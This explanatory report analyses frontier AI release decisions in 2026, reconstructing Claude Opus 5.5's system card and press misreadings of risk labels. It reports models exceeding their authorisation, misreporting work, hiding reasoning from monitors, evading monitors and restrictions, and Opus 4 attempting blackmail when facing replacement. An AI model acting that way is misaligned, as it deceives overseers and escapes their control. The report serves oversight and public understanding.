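The card covers three cybersecurity tests: Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges; CyberGym, which uses known flaws in real software; and an attempt to attack the Firefox 147 browser. hugobowne's *Overview*, a third-party summary of the card, reports scores of 100 per cent on Cybench and 0.83 on CyberGym. Cybench was therefore saturated, and Anthropic relied instead on the newly discovered flaws to explain its decision. It did not name a score that would have changed the decision.

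### Whether Anthropic's policy required the limit

Anthropic wrote in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It had assessed four kinds of catastrophic risk under the policy, and cyberattacks were not among them.

None of the four assessments called for a limited release. Anthropic was not sure whether the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make known chemical and biological weapons, but it applied its classifiers and judged the remaining risk "very low but not negligible". It concluded that the risk from new kinds of weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. It also found that the model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The fourth risk was that the model might tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions on its own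 initiative. Anthropic rated this risk very low, but higher than for previous models, in a separate and partly redacted report.

Readers disagreed about what the footnote meant. A commenter on *anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do i think* objected to the view that the policy had failed to control the release, and suggested that Anthropic had found a specific danger of a kind the policy wasn't written for. The two views can both be true, since Anthropic did act on the danger but could apparently have sold Mythos Preview to anyone without breaking its policy. An outsider who had read only the policy would not have predicted this decision and could not use the policy to predict the next one.

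The limited release also made it harder to tell when the company's other duties began. Anthropic let its staff use an early version widely from 24 February, after a 24-hour alignment review, the first it had held for any model. It published its discussion of the risks six weeks later. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this was later than the policy allowed. The duty to publish a risk discussion begins with a release, and it is not obvious when giving a model to selected partners counts as a release.

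### What allowed the later releases

In June, Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had additional safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners, starting with those in Project Glasswing.

Anthropic called this the most capable model it had ever trained, so it had not waited for a weaker one. The safeguards had changed. In April the company had argued, in effect, that the model was too good at hacking for general release, and by June it argued that it could stop ordinary users from reaching that ability. Readers can infer from the two decisions that the safeguards had been missing in April. At the time, though, Anthropic had referred only to "the necessary safeguards" for future models, without explaining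 how well they would have to work.

### The charge that the restriction was marketing

Some critics suspected that Anthropic was advertising a model it was not ready to sell. The public could not use the model to check claims about it, and the company was preparing to list on the stock market, which it did that November.

The critics also had good reason to question the Firefox test. Mythos Preview turned flaws in the browser into fully working attacks 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. But the test version lacked some of Firefox's defences, and nearly all the successes used the same two flaws, which Mozilla has since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, the success rate fell to 4.4 per cent. Outside researchers also reported finding many of the same vulnerabilities with much smaller models.

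Defenders replied that companies selling to businesses do not normally advertise their product as dangerous. Anthropic also admitted to problems that outsiders would have struggled to discover, such as oversights in its testing that had put it at risk of underestimating the model, and conclusions that increasingly depended on subjective judgement. Keeping its best model off the market for about two months probably cost Anthropic a lot of money, unless the company lacked the computing power to serve many customers anyway.

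The June release fits Anthropic's explanation, because the company used the time to add the safeguards it had said it needed. The timing would also fit a company that needed two more months to finish a product. Caution and publicity may both have mattered, and nothing Anthropic published can settle how much each did. The 4.4 per cent figure is more useful to an outsider than the argument about motives, because it shows that the best-known number overstated the danger to an up-to-date browser.

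### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the model after internal safety tests. Most public information about the decision comes from that article and other outlets' versions of it, which sometimes disagree about who said what.

| Claim about GPT-6.1 Astra | Who stands behind it |
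|---|---|
| It fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" | Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, in a direct quotation |
| It fell short in how it reports its work to the user | Jain, in the same quotation |
| It was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always disclose its actions accurately | The Journal's account; other outlets credit the finding to Jain or to OpenAI |
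| It carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe | The Journal's account, relayed by Mint |
| It was less "lazy" on difficult tasks | Jain, mostly in paraphrase |

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) attributes the deception finding to the Journal, while Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* attributes it to Jain. The difference matters because "deceptive" is a stronger word than anything in Jain's quotation. A model that leaves a failed step out of its report may be hiding the failure or may just be summarizing poorly.

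According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Jain also said that OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and making sure it did nothing unauthorised. This plausibly explains what went wrong, since a model that gives up less easily has more opportunities to cross a boundary. Mint also reports OpenAI's statement that a different model was involved in the 20 September incident, when an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. That incident is therefore not evidence about GPT-6.1, although news reports often mentioned the two together.

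### The bar that GPT-6.1 did not meet

Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but OpenAI published neither the bar nor the model's scores with this explanation. The Science Media Centre, a British organisation that collects scientists' comments for journalists, published several experts' responses in *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision but noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined its terms for scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's also supported the decision but said the information released so far did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

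OpenAI could have given numbers, as it had for the previous model. Its launch post from early September, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes scores from what seems to be the system card's decoy test, though it gives 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol instead of the card's 56. The card also has sections on obeying restrictions and on deceiving users. If GPT-6.1 took the same tests, two or three scores would have shown whether it was slightly worse than its predecessor or as bad as Sol.

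OpenAI's explanation does not mention the Preparedness Framework either. None of the framework's thresholds measures whether a model keeps to its instructions. OpenAI may have considered the failures relevant to the safeguards that the framework requires for a Critical model, but it did not say so publicly.

### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. Asianet Newsable reported that the company planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had by then resumed training its most capable models, with their internet access cut off.

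The model a company does release tells an outsider something about its standard for release. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when reporting its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "Blocker Deception". OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how that model reported its work, yet GPT-6.2 Astra was still worse than GPT-6 Astra on one part of the same problem. Without any scores for GPT-6.1, a reader cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 was much better than GPT-6.1 or whether OpenAI accepted the weakness because of better safeguards elsewhere.

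The new model was also the first OpenAI had released with High ability in AI self-improvement, and it had Critical ability in cybersecurity. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. He argued that OpenAI was losing ground because the model was more capable but its alignment scores were similar, on tests that were becoming less reliable. OpenAI based its case for release on its safeguards, which included expanding monitoring for misaligned behaviour and limiting reduced refusals on cybersecurity to a smaller group of users.

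### Meta's delay of Muse

Meta gave outsiders much less information. In September 2026, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together, so it also served as an example of a company restraining itself.

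Meta's case for releasing Muse Spark 1.1 rested on safeguards, so a delay to another model might mean that its safeguards were not yet good enough. But "safety and security concerns" could equally refer to an ordinary software flaw or to the theft of the weights.

### Threshold or judgement

| Decision | Reason the company gave | Did a published threshold decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, limited release | Ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws | No, according to Anthropic |
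| GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved | Short of "the bar" on scope and on reporting its work | Apparently not; the bar is unpublished |
| Muse, delayed | Safety and security concerns | Impossible to tell |

A threshold came closest to determining a release decision when OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-6 Astra's hacking functions, which it had judged to be at its Critical level. But the framework only required adequate safeguards and let the company decide what they should be. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the same level and was still released. The thresholds in these frameworks have mostly led companies to add safeguards, and the known decisions to withhold a model have come from judgements made outside the frameworks.

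In April and September, those judgements made Anthropic and OpenAI more careful than their written thresholds required, which is better than releasing whatever the rules permit. But a company that can hold a model back for an unwritten reason can also drop that reason under commercial pressure, and outsiders could not show that it had. OpenAI could largely fix this for scope by publishing the highest failure rate at which it would still release a model. Anthropic could do the same for hacking, but it would first have to find a test that its models have not saturated.

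### Warnings from staff about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The article relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources "familiar with the internal debates". Some of these sources were outside the companies, so their number is not a count of worried employees.

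The sources told Mills that the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the monitors. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. There was also a debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees feared that executives would put profits before safety.

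Outsiders can check parts of this against named sources. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading some monitors than its predecessor, which makes the claim about stronger internal models more believable. Anthropic's alignment lead had written publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Readers still have to rely on people they cannot identify for how many employees hold these views and what the internal tests found.

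Mills reports replies from both companies, and neither directly disputes the account. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security. The spokesperson added that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

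The models that attacked Hugging Face included one that OpenAI had not released, which supports that last point and also complicates the idea of reserving the best models for internal use. A company that did so would still be deciding how widely its staff and automated agents could use them, but it might never publish a system card. Outsiders would then depend mainly on documents such as Anthropic's risk reports.

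## A full reconstruction of one release: Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 to the public on 22 September 2026 with a system card, so outsiders have much more information about it than about most models that companies hold back. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model was the company's first release since it called for the industry to pace frontier AI development, and outside evaluators tested the model before its release.

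Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, the threshold for helping people make known chemical and biological weapons, but judges it to be below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic also finds no sustained doubling in the speed of AI development that it can attribute to AI.

### Choosing the documents

The thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy match the terms in the Opus 5.5 card. Anyone repeating this reconstruction should check that no later version took effect before 22 September.

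Anthropic states all three conclusions in the executive summary, on page 2 of the card. The grades in the table apply only to that summary. Further detail in the table comes from the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, in which Anthropic applies the same thresholds and explains more of its reasoning. Later chapters of the Opus 5.5 card may supply a step graded "missing", so it is worth checking them before treating a grade as a criticism.

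| Step | Known weapons: treated as reached | Novel weapons: not reached | Research speed: not reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Policy, p. 6: people with basic technical training make or obtain a weapon. Stated | Policy, p. 7: a well-funded team develops a new weapon without a leading specialist. Stated | Policy, pp. 8–9: faster AI research brings on the other dangers sooner. Stated |
| Capability threshold | Policy, p. 6: "significantly help"; no number. Stated in words | Policy, p. 7: "functionally substitute" for scarce experts; no number. Stated in words | Policy, pp. 9–10: models could replace all researchers, or progress doubles because of AI. Stated |
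| Evaluation and elicitation | Opus 5 card, pp. 16–18: automated tests. Tests inferable, elicitation missing | Opus 5 card, pp. 18–25: automated tests of biological design and prediction. Tests inferable, elicitation missing | METR: five tasks in 10 working days. Opus 5 card, pp. 29–31: benchmark index, internal measures, tasks. Inferable |
| Result | Opus 5.5 card, p. 2: "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1. Comparison stated, scores missing | The same sentence, plus several weaknesses that had not improved. Comparison stated, scores missing | Opus 5.5 card, p. 2: "at or slightly above" Mythos 5.1. Comparison stated, speed-up missing |
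| Determination | Opus 5 card, p. 13: more capable than models "conservatively treated" as CB-1. Inferable | Opus 5.5 card, p. 2: "These failure modes limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise." Stated | Opus 5.5 card, p. 2: "our internal measures do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". Stated |
| Safeguards | Opus 5.5 card, p. 2: the same as for Fable 5.1. Type stated, effectiveness missing | The same safeguards. Type stated, reason for choosing them missing | Policy, pp. 8–10: Anthropic plans extra security and monitoring at this threshold. Inferable |
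| Release | Opus 5.5 card, p. 2: Anthropic is deploying the model with these safeguards. Decision stated, weighing of benefits missing | Below the threshold, so no further condition. Inferable | Below the threshold, so no further condition. Inferable |

The policy supplies the first two rows, so they are complete. The gaps start with the tests, where the reader needs information about this model.

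### Known weapons: how well the safeguards work

Anthropic's first conclusion is a precautionary designation. On page 13 of the Opus 5 card, Anthropic admits that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold. It treated Opus 5 as having passed because Opus 5 was broadly more capable than models it had already treated this way, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same argument covers Opus 5.5, which is an upgrade to Opus 5, but readers of the summary have to make that connection themselves.

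Anthropic also explains on that page that it may say little about such a threshold because, once the safeguards for a level are in place, it matters less whether a model has quite reached that level. This is reasonable, since a higher test score would not change what Anthropic does, but the summary has no figure for how well the safeguards work.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the company's latest risk report, notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which it had not noticed earlier. Afterwards, the company raised its estimate of the risk from known weapons, though not above "low". A reader would therefore want to know whether Anthropic could now detect such a gap sooner.

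The phrase "the same expanded biological safeguards" also needs checking, because the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 had changed since its release in June. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Opus 5.5 presumably has the looser version. It may be just as safe, since Anthropic may have removed mostly mistaken blocks, but outsiders can tell only if the company reports both how much dangerous material the safeguards catch and how often they interrupt people.

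### Novel weapons: which weaknesses disqualify a model

The threshold for novel weapons is much higher. In the policy's footnotes, Anthropic describes a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, trying to make something that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if such a team could use it in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Zvi Mowshowitz objected when the company introduced this wording earlier in 2026, writing in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach than the old one, which had covered any significant help.

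Anthropic argues that Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of the weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in Claude Mythos 5.1, and that those weaknesses limit how far the model can replace an expert. This is better than only stating that the scores were too low, because readers can see that Anthropic would have needed another argument if Opus 5.5 had overcome the weaknesses.

However, the summary does not name them or report how often they occurred. Readers also can't tell from "several" whether the model improved on some of the others and, if it did, whether the remaining ones are enough to disqualify it. Anthropic could give a count without describing anything dangerous.

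The Opus 5 card suggests what such a weakness might be. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic thought that model weaker than Mythos 5 in biology partly because it wasted time checking its own work and misjudged the scope of tasks, making them more elaborate than necessary. If Opus 5.5's weaknesses are of this kind, they may be less reassuring than they sound, because the threshold concerns a model working with a team of trained scientists, who might well notice an overcomplicated plan and simplify it. To rule the danger out, Anthropic would have to show that such a team could not correct the model's mistakes, which it cannot do with automated tests of the model alone.

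A modest difference from Mythos 5.1 is reassuring only if Mythos 5.1 was well below the threshold. A reader therefore also has to reconstruct Anthropic's determination that it was below the threshold, using the 1 September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic used Mythos 5 in the same way in the Opus 5 card. Repeating such comparisons invites the frog-boiling problem that Anthropic described in 2025, in which small increases add up to a large one unnoticed.

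### Research speed: what counts as a doubling

Meeting either of two conditions is enough to cross the research threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The company writes that Opus 5.5 "remains far from substituting" for them. It gives no number in the summary, but the August risk report included scores on a test of this ability. Zvi quotes 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5 and 62.8 per cent for Model 2, a stronger model that Anthropic uses only internally. An outsider cannot tell whether these scores are far from the threshold without knowing what score would amount to full replacement.

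The second part is a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic gives an example in a footnote. If computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. At twice the normal rate, two years of progress would fit into one, for an 81-fold gain. Anthropic warns that doubling the rate of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity.

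The company compares the new rate with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling and that the trend would lead to even faster progress if it continued.

Anthropic's joining sentence differs from this definition in two ways. First, Anthropic reports in the card that its measures do not show a "sustained" doubling, but the definition does not include that word. It may be shorthand for the condition about the trend continuing, but it could also exclude a doubling that had only just begun. Second, the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed, while the sentence in the summary covers only what its measures show.

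The burden of proof has moved too. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough below a threshold. Under version 3.4, the research threshold is met if Anthropic determines that one of the two conditions holds. A finding of "do not show" is therefore enough to keep a model below the threshold, but would not have been under the older rule. The change matters because Anthropic's private estimate in August was just under a factor of 2.

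### What the outside testing adds

After stating its conclusion, Anthropic adds, "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination." METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten working days and tested it on five tasks, including a version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR wanted to know whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model.

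METR described the work as preliminary and wrote that it was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR drafted the summary of its findings, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. Anthropic's sentence is accurate, but "consistent with" is a weak claim, because results on five tasks might fit an acceleration of 1.5 as well as one of 2.2. Neither organisation said that METR had confirmed the determination.

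Anthropic's own measures bear most directly on a doubling. One is its benchmark index, on which Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Fable 5 scored 161, according to Mowshowitz. To judge speed from these scores, the reader also needs to know how many points the best model gains in a year, and how many it gained in a year before AI contributed much. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post about the August risk report, notes that Anthropic showed in the report that capabilities were growing faster than linearly, though not fast enough to meet its definition of a doubling. So the company accepts that progress has accelerated, and the question is by how much.

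### How Claude can lead a quarter of the work without doubling its speed

On Anthropic's index of research automation, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. This figure, which Anthropic published five days before the release, seems hard to reconcile with the company's conclusion, although people still supervised the work.

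The two statements can both be true because one concerns who does the work and the other how fast AI improves. If the 26 per cent is a share of working time, and Claude did its part instantly, the other 74 per cent would still take as long as before, so the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an example. As Claude wrote more of the code, Anthropic found that people could not review it fast enough, and review became the new limit.

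This calculation leaves out the help that Claude gives with work it does not lead. If that help made the other 74 per cent go 1.5 times as fast, the total acceleration would be a factor of about 2.03. Research also needs computing power, which AI cannot supply just by working faster, and better research takes time to appear in a finished model. Still, the example shows that an index of 26 per cent is compatible with an acceleration above or below the threshold, so the index neither supports nor contradicts Anthropic's conclusion.

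The index is also uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind it. A model might overstate Claude's contribution or miss the small human decisions that made a project work. These errors would have to be very large to explain the whole rise from under 1 to 26 per cent, unless the ratings also became more generous over time. They could more easily make the 26 per cent figure too high or too low, so that the true share was 15 per cent, say, or 35. Anthropic could check this by having people rate a random sample of the work without seeing the model's ratings.

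To contradict the conclusion, Anthropic's measures would have to show the best models gaining capability at least twice as fast as in the fastest comparable period before AI helped, with too little extra staff and computing power to explain the increase. A forecast of such a rise should also count, since the policy includes doublings the company expects. The index is more useful for forecasting, because a share that grows this quickly gives Anthropic a reason to revise its forecast even if the measured speed-up is still below 2. The index could also bear on the first part of the threshold. If Claude led nearly all the research at an acceptable cost, and human supervision added little, Anthropic would find it hard to argue that its models were far from replacing its researchers.

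### From "very low" to "low"

Besides the three capability conclusions, Anthropic rates the risk that its models cause a catastrophe by acting on harmful aims of their own. On 24 July it rated this risk "very low" in the Opus 5 card. Two months later, in the Opus 5.5 card, it wrote that its assessment "remains" that the risk is low. A reader who compares the two summaries will see a rise in risk, with no explanation except a reference to the August risk report.

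Anthropic's reported results suggest that Opus 5.5 behaves better than Opus 5. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), the new model tried to get around its assigned limits about 85 per cent less often than Opus 5 in one evaluation. It also had the best score of any Claude model on Anthropic's main alignment test.

The dates rule out the guess more firmly. Anthropic changed the rating in its *Risk Report* (2026). The report was published in August but covers Anthropic's models up to 15 July, before the company had released either Opus 5 or Opus 5.5. The rating applies to all those models together, including the unreleased Model 2, so readers can't use it to compare Opus 5.5 with Opus 5.

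Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. But Zvi, who worked through the argument claim by claim, says that Anthropic's claims supported "very low" and that the company chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. The two accounts are consistent if the incidents made Anthropic less certain. Its models had broken into three real websites during tests that mistakenly gave them internet access, and Zvi points out that the company noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to review old records.

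He also found that the argument, as written, could not have reached "very low". One of its eight claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low", and the total risk cannot be lower than one of its parts. On this reading, the rating would have been "low" even without the extra caution. The reason for the change is stated, but in a different document from the rating, and it is not quite clear how much each consideration contributed.

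### Mistaking silence for a lack of evidence

The executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card contains no biology scores. Neither does the summary of the Opus 5 card, but that card's contents page lists chemical and biological evaluations from page 15 to page 26. The omission from the Opus 5.5 summary therefore does not show that Anthropic failed to test the model properly or had something to hide. The table should say "missing from the summary", followed by the pages where the scores ought to be.

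Trials with human participants are harder to reconstruct. Anthropic says on page 12 of the Opus 5 card that it may skip them for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would probably not change its assessment. If a card mentions no trial, the company may have skipped it for this reason or run one and left it out, so the omission does not show that it looked for uplift and found none. Some evidence may also have gone only to the EU's AI Office, since Anthropic's separate compliance framework covers the EU Code.

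Developers can make the opposite mistake and treat a lack of evidence as proof of safety. Anthropic writes in the Opus 5.5 summary that it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak". How reassuring this is depends on how many people searched, for how long and with what access, so a reader should record those details next to the quotation.

### Supplying a reason that the developer never gave

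Anthropic put Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 in the same two categories for chemical and biological weapons but gave them different safeguards. Opus 5 has the ASL-3 protections used for Claude Opus 4.8, while Opus 5.5 has the expanded protections from Fable 5.

Anthropic does not explain in the summary why it chose these safeguards. It may have doubted its conclusion about novel weapons and taken a precaution. The policy offers some support for this explanation, because the company plans to extend its protections to "an expanded set of potential use cases" for models that reach CB-2. Or it may have chosen the safeguards because Opus 5.5 performs about as well as Fable 5.1, or because one set of filters is simpler to maintain for its strongest public models. The table should record the choice as stated and the reason as missing.

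Repairing a weak argument is a less obvious form of the same mistake. In the Opus 5 summary, Anthropic wrote that the model "does not exceed Mythos 5's CB-relevant risk" and that it would "therefore" have the same protections as Opus 4.8. This does not follow, because Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, had the expanded safeguards. A model that is no riskier than Mythos 5 could be exactly as risky, and would then need the same safeguards as Fable 5. Mowshowitz asked why Fable needed its biology classifiers if Opus 5 could do without them.

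Page 14 of the same card gives a better argument, concluding that Opus 5 is less capable than Mythos 5 on novel weapons. Anthropic probably meant this in the summary. A careful reader would still copy the summary's original sentence into the table and add the corrected reading underneath, labeled as the reader's own inference.

Anthropic explains its choice of hacking safeguards for Opus 5.5, so this part of the decision needs no reconstruction. It writes that, given the model's capabilities, it chose "a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks" while it works to reduce false alarms.

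## How the press and public misread these designations

Few people will check a system card page by page, as reconstructing the release decision for Claude Opus 5.5 requires. Most learn about a designation from a headline or a short news story, where the difference between "has reached" and "cannot rule out" is easily lost.

The table compares what developers and journalists wrote about four models. The coverage of Claude Opus 4 is Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025). Nolan's *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (2025) and Goldman's *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (2026) are both from Fortune. The coverage of GPT-6 Astra is Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026), from The Next Web, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

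| Model and date | What the developer wrote | What the outlet wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic: "we could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" | Axios: "so powerful that, for the first time, it's classifying it as a Level 3" |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI: "we do not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" | Nolan, headline: "has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development" |
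| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI: "we cannot rule out the possibility that it may be capable enough" | Goldman, headline: "raises unprecedented cybersecurity risks" |
| GPT-6 Astra, 7 August 2026 | OpenAI: "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time" | Constantin, headline: "OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk" |
| GPT-6 Astra, 1 September 2026 | OpenAI: "It is the first model we are designating at this level" | Axios: "the first time any model has posed such a risk" |

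The Fortune and Next Web headlines are worse than the stories beneath them. Nolan quoted two OpenAI employees who said the company could not be sure, Goldman quoted OpenAI's "precautionary approach", and Constantin's summary includes the words "cannot rule out". Axios did not mention the precaution in its 2025 story.

Other outlets reported the designations accurately. The word "possible" makes Reuters' headline *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* correct. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026) told a general audience that this was a warning and not a final verdict. For Claude Opus 4, the headline of Perrigo's Time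 article, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, focused on the safeguards instead of the danger. Perrigo quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as saying "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

### Reading a precaution as proof

The most common mistake is to read the definition of a level as a description of the model. After reporting that OpenAI had classified ChatGPT agent as High, Nolan wrote, "This means the model can provide meaningful assistance to 'novice' actors". That would be true of a model that had crossed the High threshold, but OpenAI had only decided to treat ChatGPT agent as if it had.

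IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk, Strengthens Safety Measures* presented a possible risk as a test finding, reporting that testing "revealed it could assist non-experts in carrying out harmful actions". NTI's *Risky Business*, from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, avoids this mistake by explaining that OpenAI "believes there is a risk" that the product could help novices and is taking a precaution.

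The mistake about Astra was also one of timing. On 8 August, iClarified, a smaller site, ran the headline *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026) above a summary that correctly said OpenAI could not rule this out. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that Astra "may meet" the threshold, and on 1 September that it now believed Astra did. The headline came true three weeks later, but OpenAI's further tests could have shown otherwise. Readers who believed it in August would also have missed the real news in September, that OpenAI had reached a determination and published evidence for it.

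Some readers make the opposite mistake and take "precautionary" to mean "no evidence". RTTNews' *Anthropic Implements Advanced Safety Controls For Powerful New AI Model* reported that, according to Anthropic, Opus 4 "has not yet demonstrated a need for such strict controls". This makes it sound as if Anthropic leaned towards thinking the model was safe, but the company had not decided either way and had some worrying results. Kaplan told Perrigo that someone could try to make "something like COVID" and that the company's modelling suggested "this might be possible".

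### Connecting the safeguards to the wrong danger

Anthropic applied the ASL-3 Standard to Claude Opus 4 because of risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system card that reported this decision also described a test in which the model, facing replacement, tried to blackmail a fictional engineer. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* linked the two by opening with the claim that Anthropic was treating the model as "safety-critical" after tests revealed escape attempts and blackmail. The article's next paragraph correctly explains that the safeguards concern weapons.

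A reader could wrongly conclude that the new safeguards had dealt with the blackmail. The classifiers on Opus 4 screen for information about weapons and would not flag a threat to reveal an affair. Anthropic's new limits on outgoing data might slow a model that tried to copy itself elsewhere, but the company introduced them mainly to stop human thieves.

### Reading "below the threshold" as safe

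In June 2025 the technology site BGR reported that "so far, OpenAI says its systems are working", then added that o3 remained below the High threshold. The second statement does not support the first, because OpenAI placed o3 below High after it judged that the model lacked the dangerous ability. The quality of a model's safeguards does not determine whether it falls above or below the threshold.

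A model just below a threshold may be almost as capable as one above it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* called GPT-5.2-Codex "very capable in the cybersecurity domain" but placed it below the High threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High, did only slightly better on one of the deciding tests.

The thresholds also leave out a lot of harm. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards concentrate on the worst weapons, and Kaplan told Perrigo that some biological weapons could kill people without causing a pandemic. "We're not trying to block every single one of those misuses," he said. A framework may also leave out a whole field, as Anthropic's policy left out cyberattacks when the company limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview. A model could therefore have been below every threshold in that policy and still been dangerously good at hacking.

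Journalists can report such a determination accurately by attributing it to the company. The website of NBC DFW, a television station, carried a CNBC story that read, "The company said Sonnet 4 did not need the tighter controls." That sentence is accurate whether or not Anthropic was right about Sonnet.

### Ranking models by their labels

A model labelled High is not necessarily more dangerous than one without that label, though it is easy to assume so. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* points out that the High-labelled product performed much like o3, which OpenAI had placed below High.

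Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. When Axios wrote that no model had posed a critical cyber risk before Astra, it turned a fact about OpenAI's designations into a claim about all AI models. OpenAI had not published ratings of rivals' models on its scale. Five months earlier, Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, which is close to half of OpenAI's definition of Critical. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) avoided this error by calling Astra "the first system the company says has reached" the level.

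A rival's model may have no label only because nobody has published tests of it, as SemiAnalysis found for most of the Chinese models it reviewed. Someone who switches to such a model to avoid one marked High may end up with a model that is equally capable and has weaker filters. If customers or regulators often made this mistake, companies would have a reason to test and disclose less.

### Reading an allegation as a finding

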